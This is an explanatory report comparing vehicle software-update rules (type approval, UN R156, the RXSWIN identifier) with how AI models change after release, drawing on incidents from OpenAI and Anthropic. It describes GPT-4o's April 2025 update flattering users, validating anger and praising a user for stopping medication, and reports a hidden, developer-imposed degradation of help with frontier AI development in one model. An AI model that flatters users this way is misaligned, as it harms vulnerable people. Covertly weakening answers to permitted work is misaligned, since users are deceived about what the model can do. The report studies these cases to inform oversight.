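# What vehicle software update rules can teach the governance of continuously updated AI models

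## How vehicles are approved and how AI models are released

Vehicle software update rules are the laws and technical regulations that apply when a manufacturer changes the software of a car that is already approved or on sale. They are fairly new. For most of the industry's history, a car was finished when it left the factory, so a regulator could judge the design once. Today a manufacturer can change the braking, steering or driver assistance of cars that people already own, remotely and overnight.

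Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models also keep changing their products after release, often without notice, and few laws require anyone to reassess a model when it changes. Vehicle regulators faced a similar problem earlier and have written detailed rules to address it. How far those rules can apply to AI depends on the details of both fields, starting with how vehicles are approved and how models are released.

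### Type approval and approval extensions

The EU, Japan and the other parties to the UN's 1958 Agreement use type approval, in which a government authority certifies a vehicle design before sale. The treaty provides for common vehicle regulations and mutual recognition of approvals. The authority examines documents and sample vehicles, and the manufacturer may then build any number of vehicles that match the approved design. An approval can cover a whole vehicle or a single component or system, so one car has many approvals. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 a year.

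Tesla received one of these in 2026 for FSD Supervised, a driver assistance system that takes over many driving tasks while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority spent more than 18 months on the assessment. It spent over 3,000 hours on its own testing and carried out more than 1,000 test runs, on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and in extreme weather. It also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres that test vehicles had driven in Europe with the system to data from recent Teslas without it, and checked how Tesla had collected and analysed the data.

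The approval dates from 10 April 2026, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), and was at first valid only in the Netherlands. Other EU countries could adopt it individually or vote to allow the system across the EU. By early November, ten member states, including the Netherlands, had allowed the system. An EU-wide vote may follow on 15 December, according to the *Q&A* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group.

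An approval covers the design that the authority examined, so when the manufacturer changes the design, someone has to decide whether the approval still holds. The procedure in the UN regulation on vehicle software updates is typical. The manufacturer notifies the authority of any modification that affects technical performance or the required documents. The authority can accept that the modified design still complies, or it can ask for a further test report. It then confirms, extends or refuses the approval. An approval extension is the authority's decision that an existing type approval also covers a changed version. The authority gives each extension its own serial number and informs the other countries that apply the regulation.

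Mercedes-Benz went through this with Drive Pilot, a system that drives the car on German motorways under certain conditions while the person behind the wheel reads or watches a film. The first approved version worked only in traffic jams and heavy traffic, up to 60 km/h. In December 2024 the German Federal Motor Transport Authority extended the approval to 95 km/h, which let the system operate in flowing traffic. TÜV Rheinland is a technical service, a testing body that examines vehicles for an approval authority. Its engineers ran new analyses and driving tests for the extension, covering functional safety, cyber security and possible hazards, and wrote a report of almost 150 pages (*Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h*, 2024).

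Cars already built could also get the new version, which raised the top speed at which they could drive themselves from 60 to 95 km/h. Owners got the update free, either wirelessly or in a workshop, and Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) notes that it needed no new parts.

Smaller changes can go ahead without an extension. Tesla's system let drivers set a margin above the legal speed limit, and in November 2026 RDW approved the company's request to cut the maximum margin from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso (2026), *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. In a 50 km/h zone, that lowers the highest setting from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. The margin now also returns to zero each time the car starts, and the system has been renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW concluded that the changes would not harm the way the system works or the car drives. The existing approval still applied, so RDW did not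 amend it, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). RDW did inform the nine other countries that had adopted its approval. The changes still mattered politically, because Germany had already made the lower margin and a new name its conditions for supporting the system in the EU vote.

### Self-certification and recalls

The United States uses self-certification instead of type approval for cars. The manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards and puts it on sale, and the regulator acts afterwards. If the vehicle turns out to have a safety defect or to breach the standards, the manufacturer must recall it by declaring the problem, notifying the regulator and the owners, and supplying a remedy.

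Tesla released its driver assistance software this way in the United States, giving customers an early version, FSD Beta, without a certificate from any authority. In February 2023, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had raised concerns, Tesla recalled about 363,000 vehicles. The software could enter an intersection with a stop sign without fully stopping, and it could respond too weakly to changes in the posted speed limit. The remedy was a new software version that Tesla sent to the cars wirelessly, so owners didn't have to visit a workshop.

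RDW warns against treating the Dutch and American histories as a test of the two systems on one product, because European and American Teslas run different software versions with different functions. The legal contrast is more reliable. A European authority has to be satisfied before the first customer drives the car, whereas its American counterpart may have to find the fault in cars that customers are already driving.

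### Why software updates strained both systems

An over-the-air (OTA) update is a software change sent to a vehicle wirelessly. Before OTA updates, changing a car's behaviour usually meant changing its parts or plugging in a workshop computer, one car at a time. So an authority could reasonably assume that a car on the road still resembled the design it had on file.

OTA updates weakened that assumption. Two cars of the same approved type can now run different software, and either may differ from the cars leaving the factory that week. Type approval is also tied to production, and the regulations include a formal step for when a manufacturer permanently stops building a type. But cars need software updates long after that. Under a 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulation documents, production would not count as definitively discontinued while the manufacturer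 still obtains extensions for updates to registered vehicles. The proposal would also separate the software versions of registered vehicles from those of new ones. Regulators were still working on this part of the system more than five years after their first rules on software updates took effect.

Self-certification had a different weakness, which was that the regulator had no natural occasion to review an update. The manufacturer certifies a vehicle when it is new, but updates arrive after it is sold, and there is no approval to extend. Manufacturers can also fix a dangerous fault wirelessly without the owners or the regulator learning that it existed.

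UN Regulation No. 156 (UN R156), in force since 22 January 2021, sets international rules for vehicle software updates. It requires manufacturers to run audited procedures for updates, known as a software update management system (SUMS), and to record whether each update affects an approved system. An identifier called the RXSWIN can link the relevant software to its approval. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the British approval authority VCA, the EU has been phasing in these requirements since July 2022, starting with new approvals for manufacturers whose updates alter approved characteristics after registration, and the last deadline is in July 2029.

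A second regulation, UN R185, covers automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists its main requirements, including driving at least as safely as a competent human and continuous monitoring once the vehicles are in use. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring and "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

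UN R185 is not yet binding. Early coverage, including UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, reported that it was expected to enter into force within about a month. The formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's parties six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

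### What a deployed AI model consists of

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. People use "the model" to mean the whole system that answers a user's question, and the developer can change most of that system's parts separately.

An AI model's weights are numbers that, together with the code that runs them, determine its outputs. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights until its outputs improve. Large models have many billions of weights, and engineers cannot find a behaviour by reading them, as they might find a speed limit by reading ordinary program code.

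Before a user's first message, the model usually receives a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions from the developer or from the company whose product the user is using. It can set the model's tone, its role and the subjects it should decline. A new system prompt can change a model's behaviour within minutes without changing its weights.

Safety filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check what users send and what the main model produces. They can block a request for help with a weapon, for example. Tightening or loosening a filter changes how often the service refuses, while the main model's weights stay the same.

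Many services also run several models behind one name. Software called a router routes each request to one of them, and may send a simple question to a small, cheap model and a difficult one to a larger, slower model. If the developer adjusts the router, some users start getting answers from a different model even though the name on the screen has not changed.

Compressing the weights is even less visible. Developers often store each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs faster and on less hardware. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed model approximates the original. Most of its answers may be just as good, but some will differ, and only testing can show which.

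A model may also have access to tools, such as web search, code execution, or a user's email or files. A model that can only write text may explain how to delete a folder, but with the right tool it can delete the folder. An assessment done without that tool therefore covers a less capable product.

### Versions, and who holds the weights

Developers offer models as snapshots or through aliases. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, and its name often includes a date. An alias is a name whose underlying version can change. A business that builds on a snapshot keeps the same version for as long as the developer offers it. With an alias, the developer can switch the business to a newer version without the business doing anything. Behavior may change even with a snapshot, because the filters and other software around the model can change without a change in the snapshot's name.

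Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and it changes the model's weights. A developer may fine-tune a released model to correct a fault. Its customers may also fine-tune the model, for instance to make a general model better at legal documents. A downstream developer, a company that builds a product on another company's model, can therefore offer a version that the original developer never tested.

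A developer's control over a released model also depends on where the weights are. A hosted model stays on servers run by its developer or a cloud company, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can replace it for everyone at once, without users installing anything. The weights of an open-weight model can be downloaded, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, fine-tune it or remove its safeguards. The developer cannot update or retrieve those copies. Cars fall between the two, because each owner has a physical copy that the manufacturer can still update.

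### Release without approval

Most frontier models reach users without a licence or an approval certificate. The developer decides when a model is ready, usually after its own tests and sometimes after outside evaluators have tried it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis of many products, to meet duties that include documentation and, for the most capable models, risk assessment. It does not require them to get a certificate from an authority before release. This arrangement is closer to American self-certification than to type approval, but it is less strict than either, because carmakers certify their vehicles against binding federal standards, while AI developers measure their models largely against their own policies.

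People who ask when a changed model needs "re-approval" are therefore often assuming an approval that no authority ever gave. There is usually some earlier evidence, such as the developer's test results or an outside evaluator's report, and it is reasonable to ask whether that evidence still describes the model people are using.

For this reason, anyone proposing a vehicle mechanism for AI first has to establish what the mechanism needs in order to work and whether those conditions exist for AI models. In the Mercedes case, the German authority had an earlier approval to extend and a stated top speed that the update would raise, and TÜV Rheinland could test the new version before customers received it. Evaluators can often test a new AI model before its release too, if the developer grants access in time. But AI models rarely have an earlier approval to extend, and AI developers and regulators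 have not agreed on an equivalent of the stated top speed.

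## How AI models change after release

In 2024 the leading AI companies released a handful of new models but made hundreds of updates to them, according to The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*. The companies announced many of these updates. Others were silent updates, meaning changes to a model or the service around it that the developer does not tell users about or that users cannot identify. Developers have also accidentally changed how their models behave and learned of it only when users complained.

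### What developers announce

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, analysed 143 changelogs (developers' notes on what they have changed) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. It sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act and its code of practice for GPAI models. The term refers to large-scale harm from models that are very capable or very widely used, including harm that spreads through the many products built on them.

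By this method, 61.1% of the updates could raise systemic risk, because they added features, improved capabilities or brought a model to more people. Only 4.8% were mainly about safety or security. Average accuracy on standard tests also rose after release, by 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning. A safety assessment done at launch would therefore have covered a noticeably weaker model.

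The 61.1% is the share of updates whose type could raise risk. The researchers did not test whether each updated model had become more dangerous. The updates they thought deserved a full risk assessment included a longer maximum output for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's chatbot and the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones. The iPhone app made the model available to more people but did not necessarily change its answers. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 143, so the researchers probably counted something other than changelogs, perhaps the individual changes listed in them.

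A bigger limitation is that changelogs contain only what developers choose to announce. A company that writes detailed notes will seem to change its models more often than one that writes few. Safety work may also be undercounted, because companies have reasons not to disclose how they have adjusted a filter. Changelogs also omit faults that the developer has not found. The study is therefore better evidence of how often models change than of what the changes do. The Future Society wants the level of scrutiny to depend on the type of update, and wants someone to monitor how updates affect behaviour over time.

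### Early measurements of drift

Researchers had tried to measure such effects from outside two years earlier. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models that then ran ChatGPT. They gave each version the same eight tasks, used the default system prompt and turned down the setting that makes answers vary at random. The scores below are percentages.

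| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers (correct) | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting "happy numbers", a number puzzle (correct) | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions (answered) | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Opinion survey (answered) | 97.6 | 23.4 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Questions needing several facts (exact match) | 1.2 | 37.8 | 22.8 | 14.0 |
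| Writing code (ran as delivered) | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| US medical exam (correct) | 86.6 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| Visual puzzles (exact match) | 24.6 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 14.3 |

The test on prime numbers attracted the most attention. The prompt asked the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. In March GPT-4 did so, and its responses averaged 638 characters. In June it skipped the steps and gave only the answer, so its responses averaged about four characters. Asking for steps raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24 percentage points in March but by almost nothing in June.

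Many readers of a study of GPT-4 concluded that the model was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), objected that the study had shown a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model gets most of its capabilities from its long initial training, which the developer does not repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent. It affects which of those capabilities appear in response to a given prompt, so a model can stop doing something it is still able to do.

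Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the test. The first version of the paper had used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. Neither version was really checking for divisors, and the change was in the default guess.

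Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, which gave the figures in the table. The June version still labelled almost every number composite, but the March version got about 70% of the composites right. The two results are compatible because Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, including even numbers and others that are easy to spot. The March version seems to have classified the easy ones correctly and defaulted to "prime" for the rest.

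The code result has a similar explanation. In June, GPT-4 wrapped its code in extra formatting that stopped it from running. Once the researchers removed the formatting, about 70% of the June programs worked, compared with roughly half in March. Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

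Still, a change in behaviour can break a product. If a company's software feeds GPT-4's output straight into another program, the extra formatting stops that program from working, however good the code inside the formatting is. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this but added that the usual protection, staying on a fixed snapshot, was weak because OpenAI kept each one available for only a few months. The study, however, compared two named snapshots, so it measured what customers would experience when moving between them and did not detect a change behind a fixed name.

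### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one harmful update to GPT-4o in unusual detail. GPT-4o was the model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week in the spring of 2025. OpenAI changed it routinely, releasing five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year of its launch in May 2024.

To make such an update, OpenAI fine-tunes a base model on examples of good answers, then trains it with reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. One signal may reward correct answers, another safe ones, and another answers that users like. The balance between these signals affects how the finished model behaves.

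The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave the company's early assessment that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check. OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

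The new version praised users too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. CNN reported one exchange, retold by The Future Society, in which a user told ChatGPT about stopping their medication and having a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

The update had done well in most of OpenAI's checks. The automated tests of ability and behaviour looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model, reported that it "felt" slightly off, mostly in tone and style. The formal tests could not confirm this concern because OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its Model Spec, the document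 that sets out how its models should behave, also explicitly discourages sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the good test results and user feedback, despite the testers' concerns, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, finished it on Friday and watched the feedback over the weekend. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday 29 April (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI could reverse the update because it runs the model on servers it controls and still had the earlier version.

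People outside the company could see the problem but had trouble finding its cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what appeared to be the system prompts from before and after the rollback and looked for the wording responsible, according to Fortune (2025). But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on Sunday as a temporary fix, so the comparison could not show which wording, if any, had caused the problem. OpenAI attributed the problem to the model's training, which outsiders could not inspect.

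OpenAI afterwards promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when they are hard to quantify and the other results look good. It also said it would give more weight to spot checks by its experts and release some updates to volunteers first. It admitted that it had not announced the April update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had included too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates from then on, along with their known limitations.

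All of this is voluntary. In the Dutch speed-margin case, Tesla had to ask RDW before making a fairly small change, and RDW judged whether it was harmless. OpenAI alone decided, wrongly, that its update was safe to launch and too minor to announce.

### Faults in an unchanged model

The quality of a model's answers can also fall while its weights stay the same. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse and less consistent. Anthropic later found three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs them. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and the third, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, made the system choose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. A model's weights produce only probabilities for the next piece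 of text, and other software uses them to choose the text, so an error in that software can make the answers worse even when the model itself has no fault.

The misrouting began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. The share began to rise on 29 August and reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) also reports that about 30% of users of Claude Code, its programming tool, ran into the problem at least once. The routing was "sticky", so someone whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Two people using the same model on the same afternoon could therefore give quite different but accurate accounts of it.

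Complaints about Claude were hard to interpret because Anthropic serves it on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and the three faults hit different models on different dates. According to notices collected by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), one problem with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours, while Sonnet 4 had problems for almost a month. Anthropic had fixes in place by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September, according to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025). The company admitted that it had taken too long to notice the faults.

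Some users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately given them a cheaper, weaker service. The company denied this and wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its account of the faults is detailed and plausible, but users could not verify it because they had no independent record of what had been running on the servers.

### Changes to prompts and settings in 2026

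Anthropic received similar complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026, and this time they were traced to three changes it had made deliberately. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers, because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests the lower setting was much faster and only slightly less capable. A message in the program explained the change, so it was not a silent update, but most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Users objected to the change, and Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

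The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save computing costs. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments helped hide it, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

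On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep the model's final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and the text between its actions to 25 words. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. They removed the instruction on 20 April.

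Users had noticed the change well before Anthropic published its explanation. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described people on several forums swapping examples and test results to work out what had changed. A senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that Claude had "regressed to the point it cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Anthropic's staff were slower to see the problem, partly because many of them used a different build of Claude Code from the public, as InfoQ (2026) also noted.

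None of this affected businesses that used the same models through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model. An evaluator who tested the models through the API would therefore have missed the problems in Claude Code. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release riskier changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version.

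### A safeguard that users could not see

In June 2026 Anthropic deliberately limited one of its models, Claude Fable 5, almost in secret. When users asked for help developing frontier AI models, for example by designing training infrastructure, Anthropic would make the model less effective without telling them. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, the safety document published with the model. It gave its reason as concern that recent models could speed up their own development.

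The passage, which Willison (2026) quotes, lists several possible methods. Anthropic could modify the prompt, use steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction), or apply a light form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. According to the system card, users would still be talking to Fable 5, though a hampered version of it. Fortune (2026) incorrectly described the measure as a switch to a less capable model.

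Researchers found the paragraph within hours of the release, and the backlash was immediate, according to another Fortune article (2026). Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within days. It would now send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user each time, and it would give API customers a reason for the refusal. The company's explanation, reproduced in a later post by Willison (2026), was that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner.

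That trade-off is real, but Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention that a researcher who gets a poor answer from a hampered model may assume it is the best the model can do. The limits were part of the original release, so strictly speaking they were not an update, but no technical barrier would prevent a developer from adding the same kind of limit to a model already in use.

### Sorting changes by what moved and who could notice

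These cases involve different parts of the service, and the people in a position to notice also differed.

| What changed | Case | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI's expert testers before launch, and users within days |
| System prompt | Length limits in Claude Code, April 2026 | Users, from worse code, and Anthropic, once it ran wider tests |
| Default setting | Reasoning effort in Claude Code, March 2026 | Any user who read the message in the program |
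| Filter or other safeguard | Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Readers of the system card, but hardly anyone from the answers alone |
| Router | Claude Sonnet 4 requests on the wrong servers, August 2025 | Affected users, from uneven answers, and Anthropic, from its server data |
| Serving software | Corrupted text in 2025, deleted reasoning in 2026 | Affected users, though only Anthropic could find the cause |

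OpenAI and Anthropic knew they had changed the weights, prompts, settings and safeguards, even where they misjudged the effects, so a rule requiring them to announce such changes could have worked. It would have done little about the misrouted requests or the deleted reasoning, because Anthropic did not know about those faults until it investigated. Only monitoring the running service could have exposed them sooner.

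A fixed snapshot name would not have helped much either, since in this list only the GPT-4o update replaced the weights for everyone.

Outsiders who detect a difference in a model's behavior still have to explain it. TAIRC's *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* describes a hypothetical case in which a public agency tests a model on Friday, repeats the test on Monday and gets different answers. The developer may have updated the model, or the agency may have used an alias that now points to a newer version. A safety policy or a tool may have changed. The difference could also be random or come from a flaw in the test. The agency can rule out some of these causes by using a snapshot and carefully recording its settings, but it needs information from the developer to rule out the rest.

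Outside evaluators may miss rare changes. When the misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, an evaluator who sent 100 independent questions would have had about a 45% chance of missing it. The sticky routing made detection harder, since one evaluator might get many bad answers and another none. The hidden limits in Fable 5 would have been even harder to find, because they applied to about one request in 3,300, all on a specialised subject. An evaluator could repeat an ordinary safety test every day without ever asking about that subject.

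## Version identifiers, update records and notices to users

A vehicle inspector can plug a reader into a car to find out which approval covers its software. UN R156 provides the identifier for this, the RXSWIN, and requires manufacturers to record each update and have a way of telling users about it. AI companies offer parts of this, mainly model version names and lists of changes.

### How the RXSWIN works

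RXSWIN stands for "RX Software Identification Number", where X is the number of a UN regulation. RX79SWIN, for example, identifies the software that matters for a car's approval under UN Regulation No. 79, on steering. The manufacturer defines each RXSWIN, and one car can have several. The binding definition is in paragraph 2.2 of UN R156, which the EU published in its Official Journal L 82 of 9 March 2021.

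The identifier (RXSWIN) can be a short code that contains no information about the software. The manufacturer keeps the details in a register that authorities can audit. For every RXSWIN, the register describes all the relevant software before and after an update, with version numbers and "integrity validation data" such as hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing a single character in the file almost certainly changes the hash, so anyone with the registered hash can check whether a car's software is the registered version. UN R156 also requires the manufacturer to have a process for making this check on the car's components.

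Inspectors can read the RXSWIN through a standard electronic interface, which must at minimum be the on-board diagnostics port that workshops use. The original regulation also lets manufacturers keep the RXSWIN off the vehicle. A manufacturer that does so must declare to the authority which software versions belong to which approvals, renew the declaration whenever a version changes, and make the version numbers readable through the same port. In both cases, the manufacturer must protect the identifiers or version numbers on the vehicle from unauthorised changes and explain to the authority in confidence how it does so.

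Under paragraph 7.2.1.2.1, the manufacturer must change the RXSWIN when a modification of approval-relevant software leads to an approval extension or a new approval. Ordinary build numbers track smaller changes, which do not require a new RXSWIN.

| Event | Software version | RX79SWIN |
|---|---|---|
| The authority approves the steering system | 4.1 | A |
| The manufacturer fixes a minor bug, and the approval still applies | 4.2 | A |
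| The manufacturer adds a steering function, and the authority extends the approval | 5.0 | B |

Two cars with RXSWIN A may run different software, but the same approval covers both. A mechanic diagnosing a fault needs the version number, while an inspector checking whether the car is legal needs the RXSWIN. When Tesla cut the maximum speed margin of its driver assistance system, RDW left the approval unchanged, so the RXSWIN rule would not have required a new identifier, even though drivers could notice the difference. Extending an approval, as was done to let Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot run at 95 km/h, does require a new RXSWIN.

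For every update to a vehicle type, however small, the manufacturer has to record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, which of those have type approval, and whether the manufacturer asked an authority to approve the change. The manufacturer also confirms that the update passed its tests, lists the vehicles that will receive it, and checks that it is compatible with their last known configuration. Authorities can use the register and the list of vehicles in approvals, production checks, market surveillance, recalls and periodic inspections.

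### Disputes over where to require it

The original text of UN R156 sets rules for vehicle types that use an RXSWIN but does not say that every vehicle type must use one. A revised version, the 01 series of amendments, changes how manufacturers must implement the identifier. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it in November 2025 by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. No country objected in the following six months, and the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) gives 4 June 2026 as the date it became binding on all parties that apply the regulation.

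The experts who work on UN R156 then had to settle what the new text meant. One paper, also summarised under GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, interprets it broadly, so that a manufacturer that wants to update cars already registered needs a separate RXSWIN for every approval it assesses during the update process, except for systems whose software it does not plan to update. The paper also proposed dropping the duty to declare each new software version to the authority, arguing that manufacturers would already be declaring versions under each regulation.

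Using the RXSWIN this broadly means amending many other regulations, since brakes, steering and driver assistance each have their own. In February 2026, France presented a review of these regulations to the UN working party on noise and tyres. OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, doubted that RXSWIN provisions in every regulation would add anything and warned of a "circular reference" with UN R156. When asked about timing, France said the forum had set no deadline but wanted the work done promptly, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026).

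In September 2026 the United Kingdom presented a package of such amendments to the working party on automated vehicles, which put the revised text on the agenda of its next session. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* lists changes that would also apply the identifier to earlier versions of seven regulations, including those on brakes and steering.

AI developers could create a version number quickly, but the UN's experience suggests that it would take longer to include it in every rule, contract and test report that depends on a particular version. For example, a hospital's purchasing contract and an evaluator's safety report would both have to state which version of a model they cover.

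### What drivers learn about an update

Before an over-the-air update is installed, the manufacturer must be able to tell the vehicle user the update's purpose, any changes to the car's functions, how long installation will take, which functions will be unavailable during installation, and anything the user should do to install it safely. The stated purpose can include whether the update is for a recall, safety or security. Afterwards, the user must be able to learn whether the update succeeded, what it changed and whether the manual has changed. One notice can cover a group of similar updates.

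These duties are weaker than they first appear. UN R156 requires the manufacturer to show that the user "is able to be informed", not that the driver has read the notice. "User" also covers owners, fleet managers' staff and technicians, so a message to a fleet manager could be enough for a company car. The notice tells the driver what the car will do differently but does not have to include test results, and the evidence that the change is safe stays with the manufacturer and the authority.

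AI companies could adopt this division easily, because a list of changed functions is short and most users don't want a test report. But a notice can include only what the company knows. OpenAI could have announced the purpose and intended improvements of its April 2025 GPT-4o update in advance without mentioning the flattery, which its tests had missed.

The timing of notices would also need adjusting. A car receives an update at a definite moment, and the manufacturer can show a message on the screen first. A hosted model may change in the middle of a customer's project, so notice "before the update" is useful mainly if the customer has time to test the new version or can keep using the old one for a while.

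### What OpenAI promises about versions

OpenAI's developer documentation offers something close to this. The *GPT-6 Astra* page says that snapshots let customers lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". For older models, the company lists dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 next to the plain name gpt-4o, so a customer can see the several versions and choose one.

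For GPT-6 Astra, however, the list of "all available snapshots and aliases" has a single entry, gpt-6-astra, with no date. Readers cannot tell from the name whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Another name, chat-latest, always points to the newest model in ChatGPT's paid plans. In its *Changelog*, OpenAI recorded a change to chat-latest on 24 November 2026, said it would update the underlying version regularly, and recommended the GPT-6.2 models for finished products. OpenAI calls chat-latest a "snapshot" in the same entry, although it works like an alias.

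A model can also change without getting a new name. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in both ChatGPT and its API, but kept the name. Although this was not a silent update, readers of a paper that named only "GPT-5.5 Instant" would also need the date of the tests to work out which version was used.

OpenAI has clearer rules for withdrawing models. A model is active, deprecated (OpenAI has announced its retirement but customers can still use it) or shut down, and OpenAI promises to notify affected customers by email and in its documentation. The notice period varies. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company told users of some older image models on 2 June 2026 that it would shut those models down on 1 December, six months later. It notified users of two chat models on 8 May, and they had until 10 August, about three months, according to OpenAI's list of model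 names.

These promises help a customer plan, but they apply to the model's name and don't provide a register of the filters, routers and serving software around it. OpenAI's Chat Completions API does have a field called system_fingerprint, a code that represents the model's backend configuration and is meant to let customers notice when it changes.

### A two-level identifier for a model service

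A model service could have two identifiers that work like a vehicle's build number and RXSWIN. The build identifier would change whenever the company changed any part of the service that can affect the answers, including the weights, system prompt, filters, router, tools, default settings and serving software. The assessment identifier would change only when a modification needed a new assessment, and it would point to the evidence that covers the current service.

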